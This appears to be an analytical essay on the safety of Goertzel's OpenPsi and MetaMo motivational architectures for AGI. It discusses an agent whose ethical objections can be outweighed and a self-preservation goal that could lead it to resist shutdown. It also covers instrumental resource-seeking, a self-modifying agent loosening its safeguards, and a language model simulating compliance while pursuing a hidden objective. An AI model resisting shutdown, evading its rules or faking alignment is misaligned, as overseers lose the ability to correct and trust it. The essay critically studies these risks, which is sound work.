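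*preference = λ · fast + (1 − λ) · slow*

The fraction *λ* rises with urgency and arousal, and falls when the situation is ambiguous or might cross an ethical boundary. In the student's case, empathy alone scores higher on the fast path, and empathy followed by breathing scores higher on the slow path. Suppose the fast path gives empathy alone 0.6 and the combination 0.4, while the slow path gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With *λ* at 0.5, the weighted scores are 0.4 for empathy alone and 0.6 for the combination, so the agent chooses the combination.

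At stage 10 the governor moves the agent only part of the way from its old state to the proposed new one. If the proposed state lowers a value from 0.9 to 0.5 and the governor moves the agent a fifth of the way, the value drops to 0.82. Individuation makes these steps smaller and transcendence makes them larger. But smaller steps don't guarantee stability. If the proposed state tripled a value every cycle, moving a fifth of the way would still raise it by 40 percent each time.

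Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they have not finished the mathematical link between their scoring rule and MetaMo's stability condition. Their new scheme sets the modulators first and makes appraisal depend on them, whereas in the earlier scheme appraisal updated the modulators. A proof about the earlier update rule would therefore not automatically apply to the new one.

### Can an ethical objection stop an action?

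The slow path scores each action separately for every goal. For each goal, it takes the geometric mean of the considerations in the action's favour and multiplies it by one minus the strength of each objection. It then adds up the results, weighted by the importance of the goals:

*Score = Σ weight × (geometric mean of considerations) × Π (1 − objection)*

Mikeda and Goertzel write that the objections have "veto-like force", especially when they concern legitimacy or safety. An example with invented numbers shows that their force depends on where the designer enters them.

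Suppose the distressed student mentions chest pain. Action A is to assure the student that it is only anxiety, which would be comforting and fit the agent's role as a calm guide. But the agent can't know whether that is true, so Action A has a legitimacy objection of 0.9. Action B is to sympathise and suggest seeing a doctor. Care has a weight of 0.6 and legitimacy a weight of 0.4.

| | Care | Legitimacy | Objection | Total if the objection counts only against legitimacy |
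|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.54 + 0.032 = 0.572 |
| Action B | 0.6 | 0.5 | None | 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.560 |

Action A wins because the objection removes nine-tenths of the legitimacy term but leaves the care term untouched. The strongest possible objection, 1, would reduce A only to 0.54. B would then win, but A would still win if B scored 0.5 on care. If the designer enters the 0.9 objection against both goals, A falls to 0.086 and B wins easily. The formula permits this, but Mikeda and Goertzel give no rule that requires it.

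The geometric mean has a similar limit. It gives extra weight to low scores, as CogPrime's power average does with a power of −1, but only among the considerations for a single goal. The rule combines goals with a plain weighted sum, so a high score for care can make up for a very low one for legitimacy.

The fast path can weaken an objection further. Suppose the objection is so strong that the slow path gives A a preference of 0 and B a preference of 1, while the fast path gives them 0.7 and 0.3. In an urgent situation where *λ* is 0.8, A gets 0.56 and B gets 0.44. The design lowers *λ* when it detects an ethical risk, but high urgency and arousal raise it. A designer who wanted a veto could remove forbidden actions before the scoring starts. The agent would still have to recognise those actions, and Mikeda and Goertzel say that their representation of values and legitimacy remains "underformalized".

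### The software in 2026

Mikeda and Goertzel describe their paper as an architectural synthesis, not "a complete implemented system". However, some code for MetaMo is public. In *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, the Hyperon project presents the framework as a way to ensure stability, adaptability and ethical alignment, and directs readers to the code on GitHub.

SingularityNET's *MetaMo Prototype* is a more modest, experimental Python program that chooses an assistant's next action from seven options, such as answering, asking for clarification or searching. A language model from OpenAI or Google rates the user's request for urgency, ambiguity and similar qualities. A separate engine then scores the options using goals, "anti-goals" and modulators that persist from one turn to the next. The program only simulates the search and verification steps.

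The prototype comes with scripted test conversations that developers can replay to look for problems such as oscillating signals or drifting anti-goals. The project's documentation does not describe a test of the contraction condition, and SingularityNET had not published a packaged release by June 2026. Separately, a contributor's project page, *OpenCog Hyperon: OpenPSI*, reports a working port of OpenPsi's demands to MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language, but gives no performance figures.

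The new motivational layer is meant to run on OmegaClaw, an agent program that combines a language model with Hyperon's memory and reasoning. Goertzel, in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, describes its first agent, Max Botnick, as self-modifying but well short of human-level AGI. When a colleague asked Max to audit seven of its beliefs about itself, Max found nothing wrong, but a challenge from another colleague revealed that some of the beliefs were inflated. Max wrote in one message that outside challenge had exposed five, and in another that the colleague had caught two. The episode is anecdotal, but it illustrates a practical difficulty for metagoals, since an agent that misjudges itself may also misjudge how far its goals have changed. Max later wrote code to look for contradictions between its beliefs, but reported that the code was not yet running continuously.

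Experiments on the newer ideas had barely begun by the summer. In July, Goertzel wrote that tests of how well goals recover from damage would be done "soon". In August, his *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* listed motivation with multiple objectives among the components that his team planned to add to OmegaClaw and test one at a time. The team did not yet have the set of tests it needed for this. It was still moving control of its agents, step by step, from the language model to the symbolic system that would hold the agents' explicit values.

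## Would ethical goals placed in OpenPsi make an AGI safe?

In his 2012 overview of CogPrime, Goertzel claimed that an AGI with a "commonsensically ethical goal system" and rigorous reasoning under uncertainty should reliably behave far more ethically than any human. He called a guarantee of ethical behaviour infeasible and pointed out that no human offers one either.

Goertzel bases this claim on consistency. People have conflicting motives and often act against their principles, whereas a CogPrime agent mostly chooses actions that its reasoning links to its goals. He therefore expects ethical goals and sound reasoning to produce ethical behaviour. But the same consistency would make an agent with badly chosen goals more dangerous than one that pursued them inconsistently. He also acknowledged that his team had not developed any CogPrime system far enough for experiments on its ethics to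 be meaningful.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) give the fullest plan for improving the odds in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, where "Friendliness" means acting for human benefit. They recommend giving the agent a few explicit top goals, letting it work out subgoals, and having those goals govern a large share of its activity. To keep a top goal stable, they would embed it in a network of related concepts, which might still guide behaviour if someone removed the goal itself. They prefer this to a simple variable that has to stay above a threshold, such as hunger, although OpenPsi's demands are close to variables of that kind.

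They would also teach ethics in stages. A young agent would learn to share with its peers before anyone explained abstract justice to it. Its teachers would have to follow their own principles in front of it and give reasons for their praise and criticism. In OpenCog, the agent would start with a bias towards seeking its teacher's approval.

Goertzel and Pitt also want the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with humans closely involved. This requires an agent with a strong built-in motivation to consult others before it changes itself. OpenPsi's need for affiliation is the nearest equivalent, but an agent could satisfy that need without taking anyone's advice about changing itself.

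Goertzel and Pitt wrote that the team had not chosen OpenCog's social demands at the time to promote friendliness, and that demands such as energy would need others to temper them. Ethical goals could be added to OpenPsi, but the game characters did not yet have any.

### Which values to build in, and which to teach

In *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), Goertzel listed eight top-level goals as a first attempt:

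| Goal | What the agent should promote |
|---|---|
| Joy | As much pleasure as possible for sentient beings across the universe |
| Growth | As much new pattern as possible throughout the universe |
| Choice | The greatest possible ability of sentient beings to make choices |
| Continuity | The persistence of patterns over time, as a counterweight to growth |
| Novelty | New information in the agent's own perceptions, actions and thoughts |
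| Human fulfilment | The pleasure and fulfilment of humans as a whole |
| Human pleasure with the AGI | People's satisfaction with the agent and their dealings with it |
| Self-preservation | The agent's survival, possibly through copies or successors |

Goertzel would state most of these goals in ordinary language and tell the agent not to fixate on the wording. By living and working with humans, the agent would learn everything more specific, such as what fulfils people or how a particular culture treats its elderly. It could also revise the top-level goals. Goertzel worried that a highly advanced mind with permanently fixed goals might develop a contorted psychology as it worked around them, much as people use birth control to work around an evolved drive to reproduce.

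The list does not weight the goals, although their weights would matter a great deal. Goertzel acknowledged that the goals closely match his own values and that people who prefer older traditions would be less happy with the result. He also expected the agent to be more consistent than its teachers. For example, it would not value feeding a starving child nearby far above feeding one on the other side of the world.

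An agent might learn to imitate its teachers' values without adopting them. Goertzel answered this worry with his Value Learning Thesis, in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Suppose people teach a system their values consistently and thoroughly as it grows from below human intelligence to the human level. If the system has little computing power to spare, Goertzel thinks it will very probably come to hold those values. He argues that because human values are complicated, faking them is harder than having them, just as a web of lies is hard to maintain.

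This argument is most plausible for a young system with scarce resources, and it gets weaker as the system gains computing power. It also leaves out a third possibility, that an agent might learn a simpler value that usually produces the same behaviour, such as pleasing whoever is judging it. That would require no elaborate deception and might be easier to learn than human ethics. Goertzel's design encourages this, since the agent starts out seeking approval and one of its top-level goals is for people to be satisfied with it.

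Goertzel himself describes a related failure. An agent can rarely calculate a goal such as novelty exactly, so it works with approximations. If an approximation is bad, the agent may conclude that it is already experiencing plenty of novelty and has nothing to gain from a better measure. He writes that the same could happen with the goal of making people pleased and fulfilled.

The essay also draws on an argument by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. Suppose someone tells an AI to maximise human happiness, and it proposes putting everyone on a dopamine drip while knowing that nobody meant this. Loosemore argues that an AI which ignored meaning so badly would have failed much earlier, for instance by writing a sonnet when asked to stack two blocks. This is a good reason to doubt that a capable AI would misunderstand the request, but a weaker reason to expect it to care about what people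 meant, because an agent can interpret requests correctly for years while doing so serves some other goal.

Goertzel's second thesis, the Value Evolution Thesis, is about what happens after the agent reaches human level. He argues that an AGI with human-like values that improves itself cautiously will have roughly the same range of possible futures as a population of humans who upgrade their minds with similar care. Both would check each change and reverse obvious mistakes. Goertzel also assumes that both the AGI and the humans regard a mind as the same mind whether it runs on neurons or on chips.

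The second thesis offers limited reassurance to people alive today. Goertzel expects either process to lead to values radically different from current ones, though each step would be acceptable to the mind taking it. The upgraded humans might become indifferent to people who had not been upgraded. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), he called both theses far from definitively proven, but more solid and relevant than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's opposing arguments.

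### Are several limited needs safer than one reward?

Goertzel and Bach both reject the idea of a single reward, but for different reasons. Mikeda and Goertzel want an agent designed to keep its needs in balance so that it does not pursue any single objective relentlessly. Bach, Coutinho and Lichtinger (2019) claim in *Extending MicroPsi's Model of Motivation and Emotion for Conversational Agents* that a single reward does not drive human behaviour. Even if they are right about people, it does not follow that a machine with several needs would be safe.

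Limited needs remove one danger, that an agent will keep seeking more of the same thing. Suppose an agent has an energy target of 0.8 and scores its condition by the squared distance from that target, with lower scores being better. At 0.8 the score is zero, and at 0.9 it is 0.01, so energy beyond the target makes the agent slightly worse off.

But the agent with a target may still be a utility maximiser. If it always chooses the action with the best expected score, and the scoring rule stays fixed, it maximises a score that peaks at the target of 0.8. An agent with several needs and fixed weights also maximises a single score, the weighted sum across its needs. OpenPsi's weights and modulators can change, which complicates the comparison, but an agent that picks the action with the highest weighted score is still maximising that score at that moment.

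A need with a limit can also give an agent a reason to collect resources without an obvious limit. Suppose the agent needs one working power source, and each source has an independent 5 percent chance of failing during the year. With one source, the agent has a 5 percent chance of running out of power. With two, the chance is 0.25 percent, and with three it is about 0.01 percent. The third source still helps, but far less than the second. If the agent treats the cost of each source as equal to one percentage point of risk, it stops at two. If other people bear the cost and the agent ignores it, the agent has a reason to keep adding sources.

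This is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Bostrom (2012) defended it in *The Superintelligent Will*, together with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A purely reactive OpenPsi agent, which looked for power only when its battery ran low, would avoid much of the problem. But CogPrime's goals can cover the future as well as the present, so an agent that plans ahead can have a reason to get a spare battery before it needs one.

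OpenPsi also makes some of these means into goals in their own right. An agent that needs competence may want more control over its surroundings. An agent that needs certainty can get it by studying people or by restricting what they can do. The urge fades once certainty reaches its target level, but this limits the agent very little if it rarely gets there, and a world full of free people is hard to predict. Goertzel's 2015 list also makes self-preservation a top-level goal, which could give the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

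Limits are also a poor fit for ethics. Suppose an agent's need for legitimacy has a target of 0.8, its current level is 0.9, and a convenient lie would lower it to 0.85. The need would still be satisfied, so it would create no urge to be honest. Similarly, an agent that has comforted one person may have met its need for nurturing and so have no urge to help the next.

Three of Goertzel's eight goals avoid this problem because he words joy, growth and choice as quantities to maximise, but this removes the protection that limits provide. For example, an agent that gave enough weight to joy across the universe might sacrifice the people around it to create a larger number of happy digital minds. Goertzel includes goals that would count against this, such as human fulfilment, but without weights nobody can tell which goals would prevail.

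A more promising arrangement would limit what the agent wants for itself and firmly prohibit it from harming others. The objections in the 2026 scoring rule are a step in that direction, but a high score for care can outweigh them, as the chest-pain example showed.

### The debate with Luke Muehlhauser

Between January and May 2012, Goertzel debated these dangers in writing with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. Muehlhauser defended Bostrom's two theses. Goertzel replied that it hardly mattered which combinations of intelligence and goals were possible in principle. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" that intelligence and goals are closely related in practice. He doubted that a superintelligence would devote itself to something as pointless as calculating the digits of pi.

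Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that if humans can build human-level AIs at all, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals. That does not establish which goals developers are likely to choose, so Goertzel could still be right that some combinations of intelligence and goals will be rare. But Goertzel's thesis only helps the case for OpenPsi if greater intelligence tends to bring goals that are good for people, and he gave no argument that it does.

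In discussing instrumental convergence, Goertzel accepted that some means are useful for a wide range of goals. He denied that this makes carefully engineered AGIs likely to pursue them, and thought the conclusion depended on something like natural selection among competing AIs. Muehlhauser answered that planning was enough, because an intelligent system looks for whatever will help it reach its goals. The example of the power sources supports Muehlhauser, since that agent has no rivals. Goertzel's objection still has some merit, because the agent's other goals and the drawbacks it considers determine how far it pursues such means.

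Muehlhauser also argued that rules against seeking power would not hold if designers placed them outside the agent's final goals, because a superhuman AGI would see that it could achieve those goals better by getting around the rules. Goertzel did not answer this point in the exchange. By 2024 he was making a similar argument, rejecting guardrails and unchangeable code as safeguards for advanced AI.

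An OpenPsi agent wants legitimacy, among other things, so it has some reason to protect it. A list of forbidden actions and a governor that limits how fast the agent's state may change are outside rules, unless the agent also wants to keep them. An agent that could rewrite its own code might have good reasons, given its own goals, to loosen both.

Muehlhauser described a superhuman AGI as a system with great power to optimise the world according to its preferences. Goertzel compared this to a dog seeing a human as an "eating and mating power", and doubted that optimisation would be a useful way to describe such a mind. He may be right, but this undermines his own case for CogPrime, which he expects to be ethical because it rationally pursues explicit goals. If those goals no longer explain the behaviour of a more advanced version, making them ethical gives much less assurance about what it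 will do.

Muehlhauser asked more than once why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid and replace it, when keeping a goal is usually the best way to achieve it. Goertzel's closest answer was that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so real minds also rely on implicit processes, which may pull them away from certain goals. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. His answer also raises a problem for giving an AGI ethical goals, since processes that could pull a mind away from calculating pi might also pull it away from being kind.

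Muehlhauser also failed to meet a challenge from Goertzel, who had asked for a clear argument that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. Goertzel complained that people at the institute kept saying that a mind picked at random would be unfriendly, when nobody proposed to build a random mind. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute had never published a satisfactory formal argument of the kind Goertzel wanted, and said he planned to write one for whatever view he ended up holding. At the end, Goertzel admitted that he could only argue that a well-raised OpenCog might be benevolent, though he had a strong intuition that it would be.

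### Is a human-like motivational system safer?

Goertzel and Pitt rejected the argument that copying human motivation is the cautious choice. That argument rests on people being the only known example of minds with roughly human ethics. But people are often unethical, and those who gain great power without oversight often abuse it. Nobody knows how a mind that could outwit everyone else would behave if it had human-like motives.

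They also doubted that developers could copy the parts of human motivation that matter. In their view, human empathy has roots in infancy, in a parent's touch and in the ability to synchronise breathing with other people. A robot or a chat program has no such history. They concluded that an AGI should depart significantly from human motivation and have more precise goals than people do.

OpenPsi therefore fits awkwardly into Goertzel's ethical argument. Its needs and modulators come from a theory of human psychology, but he expects explicit goals and probabilistic reasoning to make an AGI more ethical than humans. Some of these human features could even interfere with ethical behavior. In the 2026 version, urgency still makes the agent think less thoroughly, so it might consider other people least carefully in an emergency.

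The human-like parts might help in other ways. People may more easily predict an agent whose concern or frustration resembles their own, and a need for affiliation gives an agent some reason to stay on good terms with them. But humans with a strong need to belong also flatter their friends and help persecute outsiders. Whether such a need makes an agent safer depends on whose company it seeks and what those people approve of.

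### Explicit values and a language model

Goertzel's 2012 argument assumed that an agent's explicit goals and logical reasoning would guide most of its behaviour. In the 2026 design, a language model helps suggest the actions the agent chooses from, and the agent's values only affect which of the suggested actions it picks. If a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan and every suggested reply praises it, the agent will praise the plan even if its scoring rule gives honesty great weight. Logical inference and memory also suggest actions, which helps if they supply an honest reply.

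A similar problem arises after the agent has chosen an action. Mikeda and Goertzel have the agent select an abstract action, such as "clarify" or "empathise", before it produces any text, and the log records which action it chose and why. But the agent can carry out "empathise" with a sentence that misleads the listener, so someone also has to check the words against the action.

Mikeda and Goertzel concede that a system could learn to "simulate compliance while optimizing some latent objective". For example, the language model might learn to suggest whatever earns good ratings and describe it as caring or honest, so that it passes as consistent with the explicit values.

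Mikeda and Goertzel respond by keeping the system open to inspection. Developers could audit the agent's needs, its choices, its confidence in them and the governor's limits. This is an advantage over an agent whose motives are only implicit in a neural network. In an OpenCog system, a developer can in principle read the rules that connect actions to goals to see, for example, whether the agent tells the truth because it values honesty or because Bob rewards it. Goertzel has acknowledged that these rules may be hard to understand in a complex system, and suggested starting with a young one that does simple things. The language model remains the least transparent part, and an audit of the explicit values would not reveal an objective hidden inside it.

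In their June 2026 paper, Mikeda and Goertzel recommend building and testing motivational systems first in areas where developers can inspect what happens, such as conversation, before using them in human-level AGI. This is more cautious than the 2012 overview. Developers can learn from conversations whether an agent flatters, misleads or neglects people, but they can learn much less about how it would treat people if it controlled its own resources and no longer needed their approval.
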